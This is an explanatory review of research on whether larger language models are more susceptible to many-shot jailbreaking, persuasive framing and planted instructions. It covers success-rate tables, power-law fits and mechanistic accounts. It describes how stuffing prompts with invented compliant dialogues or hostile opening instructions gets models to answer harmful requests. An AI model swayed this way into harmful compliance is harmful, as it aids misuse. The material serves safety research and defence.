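# How susceptibility to persuasive framing and many-shot attacks scales with model size

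## What it means for a larger model to be easier to sway

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests that could cause harm. Its behaviour also depends on the prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies, and some prompts can move it away from the behaviour its developers trained. Many-shot jailbreaking uses a prompt that can include hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Persuasive framing surrounds a request with reasons or emotional appeals, and fabricated authority adds a false claim that an expert or official has approved it. One model is easier to sway than another if the same pressure changes its answers more often or changes them further. Researchers have asked since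 at least 2022 whether this susceptibility grows or shrinks as models get larger. The answer depends a good deal on what "larger" means and what counts as being swayed.

### Parameters, compute and capability

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts and that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

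Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so of two models, one can be larger by parameters and the other by compute. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists two DeepMind models for which this is true. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and took 546 zettaFLOPs to train (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and took 563.

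*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) uses training compute for its horizontal axis because compute predicts performance better than parameter count does. In the paper, a larger model is one trained with more compute, whether from extra parameters or extra data. Comparing model families by compute can also mislead, the paper warns, because families differ in their ratio of size to data.

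Capability is how well a model does on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It usually rises with size, but it also depends on data and training method. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Developers can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. A small recent model can therefore outscore a much bigger, older one. For this reason, some researchers no longer use size as their main measure. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, describe each test by the gap in capability between the attacking model and the model under attack.

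The cleanest way to isolate size is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to allow such comparisons. But parameters, compute and capability tend to rise together even within one model family, so a trend across the family cannot show which of them is responsible.

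A company's newest assistant may differ from its predecessor in size (which companies often don't disclose), data, safety training, and whether it works through a problem step by step before answering. It may also sit behind a filter that blocks suspicious prompts before the model processes them. If the new assistant gives way less often, its users benefit, but the comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of size.

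### Base models, assistants and learning from the prompt

Pre-training, which takes the most computation, produces a base model that only predicts how a passage will continue. Developers then turn it into an instruction-tuned model through post-training, in which they give it good answers to imitate or reward the outputs that human raters prefer. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

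A study of how refusals break down needs models with safety training, because a base model has no trained refusals and responds to a dangerous question by continuing the text in a likely way. Studies of pressure on factual answers can use both base and tuned models. By testing a base model and its tuned version at each size, researchers can begin to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses this design.

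All the pressures discussed here act through the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The same is true of in-context learning, Brown and colleagues' term for a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt. For example, if a prompt lists three misspelled words with their corrections and ends with a fourth misspelled word, a sufficiently good model will correct the fourth without being told what the task is. Each worked example is a "shot". Brown and colleagues distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot and few-shot prompts. "Few" meant between 10 and 100, because no more would fit into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 could process at once. They left open whether a model learns something new from the shots or recognises a pattern from its training.

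According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows typically held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some models could take a million or more by April 2024. Prompts with hundreds of shots became practical during that period.

### Two ways to measure the effect of an attack

The usual measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack and number of attempts. The other common measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular unwanted answer. A lower value means the answer is more likely.

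Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions that it should answer "no", and uses attacks of three strengths to try to get a "yes". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the probability of "yes" is the same for every question.

| Attack | Probability of "yes" | Expected success rate, one attempt | Expected success rate, any of 100 attempts | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 6.91 |
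| Medium | 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 4.61 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 50% | nearly 100% | 0.69 |

With one attempt per question, the evaluator will probably see no "yes" at all under the weak attack, and one or none under the medium attack. The success rate hardly changes, even though the unwanted answer has become ten times as likely and its negative log-likelihood has dropped by 2.3. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports negative log-likelihood alongside the success rate because it picks up changes even while success is still very rare. However, measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and it scores only one particular wording when a model could comply in many others.

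The fourth column shows how much a success rate depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published work has compared one method's single attempt with another's best of several hundred. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if both properly estimate the same underlying quantity. The number of attempts has to match, and the requests have to be ones that a model should refuse. Some well-known test sets include questions that break no reasonable rule.

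The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success, is another source of trouble. If the true success rate is α, the rate that an evaluator should expect to observe on single attempts is

observed rate = (share of real successes that the judge catches) × α + (share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The observed rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system. Small and large models write differently, so a judge that misreads clumsy answers more often than fluent ones could create an apparent trend with size where none exists. A small model may also "comply" with a dangerous request by writing something useless, and a measure based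 only on refusals will count that as a safety failure.

### Power laws, and trends that reverse

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Anil and colleagues use this form for many-shot attacks:

negative log-likelihood = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of shots, *K* is the curve's lower limit, and α is now the exponent, unrelated to the success rate above. If *K* is 0, *C* is 8 and α is 0.5, one shot gives a value of 8, four shots give 4, sixteen give 2 and sixty-four give 1, so each quadrupling of the shots halves the value. From one shot to sixty-four, the probability of the unwanted answer rises from about 0.03% to 37%.

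Taking logarithms of both sides explains why such a curve appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(negative log-likelihood) = log *C* − α × log *n*

This is the equation of a line with slope −α. *C* sets the line's starting height, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. (A positive *K* makes the line flatten towards the floor.) Model size could affect either one, and the effects could conflict. For example, a bigger model with *C* equal to 12 and α equal to 0.75 would start out harder to sway than the model above, but its line would be steeper, and the two lines would cross at about five shots. The bigger model would be harder to sway with four shots but easier with sixteen. An evaluator who tested only one prompt length would therefore reach a conclusion about size that depended on that length.

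Larger models usually do better. McKenzie and colleagues use "inverse scaling" for the opposite trend, in which performance on a task gets worse as the model gets better at predicting text. Scaling is U-shaped if performance falls and then recovers in still larger models, and inverted-U if it improves and then declines.

Wei and colleagues propose, as a speculative hypothesis, that performance can follow a U-shaped curve as models grow because some tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. For example, a model asked which animal a beagle is *not* may instead answer what a beagle is. Small models can do neither task and guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor well, and so score worse than chance. Large models do the task that was set. If this is right, a study that stops at medium-sized models would find a decline but could not show that performance recovers in larger ones.

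### Why size might make a model easier to sway, and why it might not

Chaiken (1980) describes a distinction that much persuasion research took from the psychologist William McGuire. To be persuaded, people must first receive a message, which takes attention and comprehension, and then yield to it. The analogy with language models is loose, but it helps locate the disagreement, because larger models could plausibly be better at receiving a message and less likely to yield to it.

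Larger models may be easier to sway because a prompt can influence a model only as far as the model can use its contents, and larger models generally use them better. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that stronger models get more out of examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a paper on defences, even defines in-context learning as something that sufficiently large models do. This ability applies to harmful patterns as well as harmless ones. If many-shot jailbreaking is a special case of in-context learning, as Anthropic suggests, whatever makes a model quicker to pick up spelling correction should also make it quicker to pick up compliance with harmful requests. The argument extends to persuasion. A subtle case for a false conclusion cannot persuade a model that cannot follow it, and a forged endorsement has no effect if the model cannot connect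 it with the request. On this view, small models resist some prompts only because they do not understand them.

The opposing argument is that a larger model should be less likely to yield. A more capable model usually has more facts stored in its parameters and gives the true answer a higher initial probability, so a false claim has to shift that probability further to change the answer. It should also be better at recognizing a prompt's purpose, for example that a long run of compliant dialogues is a set-up, or that a claimed credential proves nothing. And it may apply its training more reliably, refusing a disguised request after learning to refuse the plainly worded version. Panfilov and colleagues raise a related possibility, that familiar attacks will stop working once models are more capable than their attackers. That would be weaker protection, since it depends on attackers remaining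 less capable than the model.

Both arguments could be right. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of swaying a model is the chance that it takes in the message times the chance that it then yields. These chances might be 0.2 and 0.9 for a small model, 0.6 and 0.6 for a medium one, and 0.95 and 0.2 for a large one. The chance of swaying each model would then be 0.18, 0.36 and 0.19. Susceptibility rises and then falls with size, even though the chance of taking in the message only rises and the chance of yielding only falls. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance grows faster than the ability to use context, and over what range of sizes.

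### Three different ways of giving way

Studies measure at least three outcomes. The most familiar is whether the model answers a request it should refuse. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate and the likelihood of a compliant answer, and they assume the model has been trained to refuse such requests.

A model can also be swayed by pressure to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. This is a narrow form of sycophancy, which Bengio and colleagues define as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that makes answers less accurate. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* splits the risk of a switch into truth margin (how strongly the model favours the truth beforehand) and manipulation sensitivity (how far the pressure shifts it). Switch rates are hard to compare across model sizes because a study that counts switches only among initially correct answers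 will score small models on fewer questions, and probably on easier ones.

The remaining outcome is that the model obeys an instruction that has no authority. In prompt injection, someone hides a command in text the model should treat as data, such as a web page it was asked to summarise. McKenzie and colleagues tested a simple version. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions in them, and the last sentence contained a command. They scored the probability the model gave to the correct continuation rather than counting correct answers, so a model that was already wrong could score worse just by becoming more confident in its mistake.

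There is no strong reason to expect resistance to false claims, harmful requests and planted instructions to change together as models grow. Knowing more chemistry protects a model against false claims about chemistry, but it gives the model no new reason to refuse a request for a dangerous synthesis, and it makes the answer more useful to the person asking. Training a model to follow instructions closely may help it keep to its developer's rules, but may also make it more likely to act on a command that a stranger has left in a document.

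## Many-shot jailbreaking: how the effect grows with examples and with size

The idea that larger models are more easily swayed by a long series of harmful examples comes mainly from one paper, which Anil and colleagues at Anthropic released in April 2024. Other researchers had already used a few invented exchanges to get past a model's refusals, and Anil and colleagues raised the number to hundreds. They tested models from 2023, mainly Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Anthropic announced at the same time that it had already added protections, so the success rates are no guide to current models. The comparison by size has stayed relevant longer because hardly anyone has tried to repeat it.

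### What the prompt contains and what the tests measure

Anil and colleagues used a model without harmlessness training to write the invented exchanges. They put the attacker's real question at the end and sent the whole conversation as a single query. The basic attack needs API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users write the assistant's side of a conversation.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" measured the effect in three settings. The "malicious use cases" were requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The "malevolent personality evaluations" were yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The "opportunities to insult" were 568 harmless human-written questions, such as whether the model knows anything about Cantonese opera. For this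 setting, the researchers filled the prompt with examples of an assistant answering such questions with insults.

Only the malicious requests test whether a model abandons a refusal. Answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy or insulting a user doesn't give anyone dangerous information. Anil and colleagues reasonably treat all three as cases of a prompt overriding training, but a trend with model size in one setting may not hold in the others.

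Claude 2.0 also judged the answers to the malicious requests. The researchers gave it about a dozen labelled examples and tested it on 2,000 answers that people had labelled, where it was right about 98% of the time. It must have been more accurate than that on plain refusals, because it recorded no harmful answers in some categories when the prompt was short.

### How often Claude 2.0 complied

The share of malicious requests that Claude 2.0 answered rose with the number of shots in every category:

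| Shots | Deception | Illegal or regulated | Discrimination | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.00% |
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 0.39% | 1.95% | 0.00% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 11.72% | 8.20% | 3.91% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 31.25% | 33.20% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 39.84% | 64.45% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 57.42% | 67.58% | 39.06% |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers used the same final questions at every length and shortened prompts by cutting exchanges from the beginning, so easier questions cannot explain the rise.

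Anil and colleagues give no margins of error, but every rate in their table is a multiple of 1/256, so the 0.39% for deception at one shot is probably one harmful answer out of 256. If each rate is based on 256 questions, chance alone could move the 72.66% at 205 shots by 5 or 6 percentage points either way. That is much smaller than the rise from one shot to 205, but about as large as the gap between deception and discrimination at 205 shots. Which of those two categories appears more vulnerable also changes between 128 and 205 shots.

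The other settings needed shorter prompts. Claude 2.0 produced insults more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, the researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B (7 billion). Around 128 shots were enough to make all five models adopt the behaviour almost completely. The similar results for Mistral 7B and the much larger Llama 2 are poor evidence that size makes no difference, because the models come from different developers and rates near 100% leave no room for a difference to show.

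A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best of the other methods that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model succeeded on 2%. The 31% is near the bottom of the table's range for 128 shots (29% to 64%), possibly because the requests were different or because the judge, GPT-4, was different. This replication makes a coding error in the original experiments less likely, but Anthropic staff were still testing an Anthropic model, and they did not test the effect of model size.

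### The power law

Alongside the success rates, Anil and colleagues tracked the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, averaged over many questions, and fitted their power law to it:

average negative log-likelihood = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

As before, *n* is the number of shots, *C* sets the curve's starting height, α sets how fast the curve falls and *K* is its floor. A *K* of 0.1 would keep the probability of the harmful answer below about 90%, however long the prompt becomes.

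To see how much the exponent matters, set *K* to 0 and rearrange the equation. The number of shots needed to reach a chosen value is

*n* = (*C* ÷ chosen value)^(1/α)

Suppose *C* is 10 and the chosen value is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. The attacker then needs 10², or 100, shots if α is 0.5, and 10^1.33, or about 22, if α is 0.75.

| Shots | Value, α = 0.5 | Probability | Value, α = 0.75 | Probability |
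|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 1.25 | 29% |
| 22 | 2.1 | 12% | 0.98 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37% | 0.32 | 73% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 54% | 0.16 | 86% |

A model with a larger exponent can also become vulnerable sooner even if it starts out safer. With *C* raised to 20, the model with α at 0.75 still reaches a value of 1 after about 55 shots, while the other model takes 100. Anil and colleagues therefore worry more about α than about *C*.

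These invented numbers suit a one-word answer. Real harmful answers can run to a paragraph, and a paragraph's negative log-likelihood is the sum of the values for all its tokens. For the malicious requests, the measured values were in the hundreds, so a value of 1 is out of reach. The model can comply regularly even when the particular paragraph the researchers scored remains extremely unlikely. The curve therefore shows the direction in which examples push the model, but it does not convert directly into the percentages in the first table.

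The fit held in all three settings. The four categories of malicious request had similar exponents, and changing the speaker labels in the invented dialogue shifted the curve's starting height considerably but left its slope about the same. The same kind of curve also described Claude 2.0's base model on six harmless question-answering tasks, which supports treating the attack as ordinary in-context learning.

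A different power law, easily confused with this one, describes repeated attempts. In many-shot jailbreaking, *n* counts the examples inside one prompt. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) instead counts separate attempts, *N*, each with a slightly altered version of the same request, and fits −log(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*). Its success rate is the share of requests on which at least one attempt has worked, so it can rise even if no attempt is stronger than the last. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct departs from this form. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues from tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that there is no fixed exponent. Requests differ in difficulty and the easy ones succeed early, which in Biroli's model makes the exponent drift slowly upwards as attempts accumulate. If so, an exponent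 fitted to the first hundred attempts is a poor guide to the next ten thousand. These findings do not apply to α, which describes a single attempt with a longer prompt.

### The comparison by size

Anil and colleagues attacked several Claude 2.0 models of different sizes. All had gone through reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. The researchers fitted a power law to each model. Larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and they had larger exponents, so the difference between sizes widened as the prompts grew. The researchers concluded that larger models "might be even more susceptible" to the attack, and that it would keep working better on larger models unless developers found a remedy that did not damage the models' abilities.

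This design is better than most because it compares models that one developer built in much the same way, but it still supports only narrow conclusions. Anthropic labelled the five models in the plot "tiny", "small", "medium", "large" and "huge", and did not give their parameter counts. Without those counts, nobody outside the company can work out how much the exponent rises when a model doubles in size. Nor can they tell whether the rise was already levelling off among the largest models, so a forecast for a model ten times bigger would be a guess.

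It is also unclear which test produced the plot. The vertical axis marks values of 0.1 and 1, which would make sense for a one-word answer but not for a paragraph of instructions, so the plot probably comes from the yes/no personality questions. Anil and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the corresponding results on insults, but the section they cite shows the psychopathy test. If the plot does come from the personality questions, the best-known evidence that larger models are easier to jailbreak does not involve a model answering a dangerous request.

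The measure is also a likelihood, and the paper has no table of harmful answers by model size. This matters because later work on open models found a case where likelihoods and behaviour did not change together.

Reinforcement learning may also have changed the small and large models by different amounts, even if Anthropic applied it the same way to each. The differences between the curves would then reflect both model size and how well the safety training worked. Base models of each size would have helped separate these two effects, but the comparison includes none.

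Anil and colleagues seem to have become a little more careful about the claim. The first version of the paper, released by Anthropic, lists among its contributions that the attack "tends to be more effective on larger models". The NeurIPS version later that year says the attack "is often more effective on larger models". The caption to the size plot says only that larger models learn faster in context on "many tasks".

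### A second law, in which size leaves the exponent alone

The paper's appendix contains a further set of experiments that fits awkwardly with the main result. They use models from an older Anthropic lineage, with up to 52 billion parameters, and two other equations. One is the bounded power law:

negative log-likelihood = *C* × (1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−α) + *K*

The new constant, *n*_c, sets roughly how many shots it takes before the curve begins to drop substantially. With no shots, the simple law gives an infinite value, while the bounded version gives *C* + *K*. The bounded version fit the curves for four model sizes well on the psychopathy questions, including at low shot counts, but Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this may be only because it has an extra parameter.

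The other equation, which they call a double scaling law, covers every size of model at once:

negative log-likelihood = *C*_n × (1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−α_n) + *C*_N × (1 + *N*/*N*_c)^(−α_N)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model, not the number of tries as in the law for repeated attempts. The left-hand term depends only on the number of shots, and the right-hand term, which replaces the fixed floor *K*, depends only on the model's size. The same six constants have to fit all the curves, and the exponent for shots, α_n, is the same for small and large models.

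Anil and colleagues found that this law accurately fitted two harmless tests, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems). On these tests, larger models did better from the start, but extra examples reduced the negative log-likelihood by the same amount at every size. The law did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions.

The main text does not separate the claim that a larger model needs fewer shots to reach a given value from the claim that it has a larger exponent. The first can be true without the second. Suppose two models have curves with the same shot-dependent part, 6 × *n*^(−0.5), but the floor is 4 for the smaller model and 1 for the larger. The smaller model needs 16 shots to get down to 5.5. The larger one gets below that with two, even though each added example lowers both curves by the same amount.

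With the same numbers, a difference in floors could be mistaken for a difference in exponents. Between one shot and sixteen, the smaller model's value drops from 10 to 5.5 and the larger model's from 7 to 2.5. Fitting a power law with no floor to each model's two points would give an exponent of 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger, although the true exponent for both is 0.5. Estimating the floor from the data avoids this problem in principle, but doing that well requires prompts long enough for the curve to start flattening.

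The appendix does not show that the main result is an artefact of this kind, because the double law failed on psychopathy, the only one of its three tests that concerns harmful behaviour. An exponent that grows with size could explain the failure, but so could the law's assumption that the effects of size and of shots simply add up. The appendix does undermine the general claim that larger models learn faster from examples, since a law that assumes models of all sizes learn at the same rate works well on two ordinary tasks. If larger models do pick up harmful behaviour faster, that may be particular to certain tasks.

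There is also some doubt about how much any of these equations can be trusted beyond the range of the data. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the simple and bounded power laws with two alternatives. One was a logistic curve. The other was a law of their own, which treats the model as starting with a prior belief about which task it faces and updating that belief with each example. They trained toy models of up to 114 million parameters on artificial data. When they fitted each equation to the whole curve, all four had almost the same error, between 0.027 and 0.028 on a normalised scale. When they fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the errors spread out:

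| Equation | Error on the whole curve | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Simple power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |

A good fit therefore does little to show which equation is right. The bounded law, which Anil and colleagues thought might be the more precise description, was the worst at prediction, though toy models may differ from real ones in this respect. The concern about large exponents involves prompts longer than anyone has tested, so it depends on extrapolation, which is where the equations differ.

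### Evidence from open models

Claude 2.0's code, data and parameters are private, so outsiders can check the size result only on other models. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families would suit this, since both come in several sizes with published parameter counts. No published study seems to have set out to repeat the comparison on such a family by fitting an exponent at each size and testing whether it rises. Arora and colleagues ran in-context learning experiments on models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, including a many-shot jailbreaking test, but they aimed to test whether their law could predict the curves and to see what post-training changes.

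The closest study to a replication casts doubt on the original findings. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests, repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They counted harmful answers but did not fit exponents.

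When the prompt opened with an instruction meant to weaken the model's safeguards, the attack's success rate typically peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell as more examples were added, and rose again near the maximum length. With an ordinary opening instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was very long. Kim and colleagues also filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, and found that prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. A power law in *n* cannot describe the dip or a separate effect of length.

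Kim and colleagues also found that ordinary questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text worked about as well too, and they report that larger models were more vulnerable to it. Anthropic also found that larger models were more vulnerable, but its explanation does not fit the filler result. Models given filler cannot be copying a pattern of compliance, because the text contains no such pattern. Very long inputs may weaken safety training in some other way that affects larger models more.

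Most of these experiments kept the hostile opening instruction, so they measure the effect of a long context combined with another attack rather than the effect of the context alone. The two smallest Llama models came from a later release than the larger ones, so differences between them may not be due to size alone. Qwen models resisted the filler and the repeated examples better than Llama models did, so the finding may not extend far beyond Llama.

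When Kim and colleagues added examples to the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell consistently, as expected under a power law, but the model still refused almost every request over most of the range. They suggest that the measure is unreliable for long prompts because it tends to fall as the context grows, whatever the context contains. The early decline could still indicate that the model would begin to comply with longer prompts, which is why Anil and colleagues used the measure. However, a steeper curve for a larger model does not establish that the model will answer more harmful requests at any prompt length an attacker could use.

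Studies of other jailbreaks on the same open families disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) tested a method that also uses invented conversation, but not hundreds of examples. The attack succeeded more often on larger models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 families, but less often on the larger model in Llama 3, which the paper tentatively attributes to newer safety data in the 70-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the general rise to a trade-off between usefulness and safety, but it did not test that explanation. It also had to assume that each developer gave all the models in a family the same safety training, and the Llama 3 result suggests that this is not always true.

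*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found the opposite with publicly known jailbreak prompts. Within the Llama and Qwen families, vulnerability fell steeply as model size increased. Judges agreed less about models that complied more often, which could have distorted the comparison, but the gap between sizes remained after a check for this. Parameter count did not reliably predict vulnerability across families. Both studies include Llama and Qwen models, so the choice of families probably does not fully explain the disagreement. The attacks also differ, and a larger model may well be better at recognising a familiar jailbreak prompt but also quicker to continue the pattern of a conversation supplied in its prompt.

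## Why better in-context learning could make size a weakness

If many-shot jailbreaking works because models learn from the examples in their prompts, larger models could be more vulnerable since they learn faster. Anil and colleagues explain the trend in Claude 2.0 this way. But an account of how examples influence a model does not necessarily explain why they influence a larger model more. The two best-known accounts contain no term for size. A third does, but it fits the attack badly in another respect.

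### Averaging over the examples

An attention head is a part of a language model that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, giving each earlier token a weight. Real models have hundreds or thousands of heads, but in an appendix, Anil and colleagues describe a toy model in which a single head carries all the information from the examples to the final question. The layers before the head condense each example into a list of numbers at the example's last token. The head averages these lists with equal weights and passes the average to the final question. The remaining layers then produce an answer that depends on the examples only through that average.

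It is easier to see why this gives a power law if each example yields a single number instead of a list. Let *v* be the mean of that number over all possible examples and *s*² its variance. The average over *n* randomly chosen examples is *v* plus some error *e*. The error is zero on average, and its variance is *s*²/*n*, because averaging *n* independent numbers divides their variance by *n*. Now let *f* be the chance of a harmful answer, given whatever the head passes on. For a small error,

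*f*(*v* + *e*) ≈ *f*(*v*) + *f*′(*v*) × *e* + ½ *f*″(*v*) × *e*²

where *f*′ is the slope of *f* and *f*″ its curvature. Over many prompts, the middle term averages out to zero because positive and negative errors cancel. The average of *e*² is *s*²/*n*, which leaves

average chance ≈ *f*(*v*) + ½ *f*″(*v*) × *s*²/*n*

The chance of a harmful answer therefore approaches a limit, *f*(*v*), and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1. If the gap is 10 percentage points with 4 examples, it is 2.5 points with 16 and about 0.6 with 64. The negative log-likelihood follows the same law if the limit is above zero.

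Anil and colleagues derive the same result in a second way. An attention head's weights must add up to one, and some of the weight goes to the marker at the start of the prompt. If that marker attracts as much attention as four examples, its share with *n* examples is 4/(*n* + 4), which is 80% with one example, 20% with 16 and 4% with 96. The weight gradually shifts to the examples as the marker's share falls, again roughly as 1/*n*.

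Neither derivation includes the number of parameters. A larger model might represent the examples more consistently, which would make *s*² smaller, but that would only change the size of the gap, and the exponent would still be 1 for every model. The toy model therefore gives a reason to expect a power law but cannot explain why the exponents in Claude 2.0 rose with size. Anil and colleagues left testing the toy model to future work.

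Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model must be wrong about real models, because equations that level off at both ends of the curve fit better than a pure power law. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the derivation assumes a small error, and so a fairly large number of examples, and therefore does not apply to the start of the curve. The difference in fit is also slight. Across the seven real models they tested, the average error was 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the best of the three alternatives, and most of the differences between equations were not statistically significant.

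Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide more direct evidence of what the heads do. They traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence after seeing labelled examples. To do this, they moved internal signals between nearly identical prompts and disabled chosen heads to see how the answer changed. About twenty heads in the middle layers mark each label with the kind of sentence it followed. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence with those marks and copy the labels that match. The models therefore look up relevant examples, whereas the toy head averages over all of them.

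Gao and Gao also found that each head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples, however many there are, which resembles the averaging in the toy model. But each head's attention to the start of the prompt was also roughly fixed, which contradicts Anil and colleagues' second route. Gao and Gao's account covers prompts with up to twelve examples, so attention might behave differently with hundreds.

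### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Another account treats each example as a clue to what kind of speaker is producing the text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Training can make the weight of the ill-behaved component very small. A prompt then changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

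odds after *n* examples = starting odds × *L*^*n*

The odds are those of the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one. *L* is the number of times likelier each example is to come from the ill-behaved component. (Real examples vary in strength, so *L* is a kind of average.)

Suppose the starting odds are one in a million. If each example doubles the odds, they are about even after 20 examples, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If each example quadruples them, 10 examples are enough.

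| Examples | Weight of the ill-behaved component, odds doubling | Weight, odds quadrupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 15 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 51% | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 97% | nearly 100% |

Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the ill-behaved component has any weight, and its text remains distinguishable from that of the rest of the mixture, some sufficiently long prompt will make the model behave badly. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, prompts built on this principle moved the output steadily closer to that of an ill-behaved component. The proof assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture and updates as Bayes' rule requires.

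This account does not naturally produce a power law. Suppose the ill-behaved component always gives the harmful answer and the other never does. If the odds double with each example, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer starts at 13.8 and falls by about 0.69 each time, to 10.3 after five examples and 6.9 after ten. Once the odds pass even, the negative log-likelihood quickly approaches zero. A power law instead drops most at the start. On logarithmic axes, the Bayesian curve would be almost flat and then plunge. However, Anil and colleagues averaged over many questions, and if different questions reach even odds at different points, the average could look like a power law over a limited range.

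The account also makes no firm prediction about size. A larger model might need fewer clues to recognise a compliant speaker, which would raise *L*, or it might give that speaker lower starting odds. *L* matters more because it multiplies the odds again with every example. Suppose a small model has starting odds of one in a million and an *L* of 2, while a large one has starting odds of one in a billion and an *L* of 4. The large model reaches even odds after 15 examples and the small one after 20. If size raises *L* even modestly, larger models could be safer with short prompts and less safe with long ones. The theory does not imply that size raises *L*, so this has to be measured.

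Arora and colleagues tried to do so. Their law is a practical version of the same rule, in which *L* also depends on an efficiency coefficient that measures how much a model updates per example. Doubling the coefficient squares *L*, so it halves the number of examples needed. They fitted the law to their toy models, which they had trained with equal compute on artificial text from five sources. Efficiency rose mainly with the length of each example, and this effect was stronger in the larger models, so they were not uniformly faster learners.

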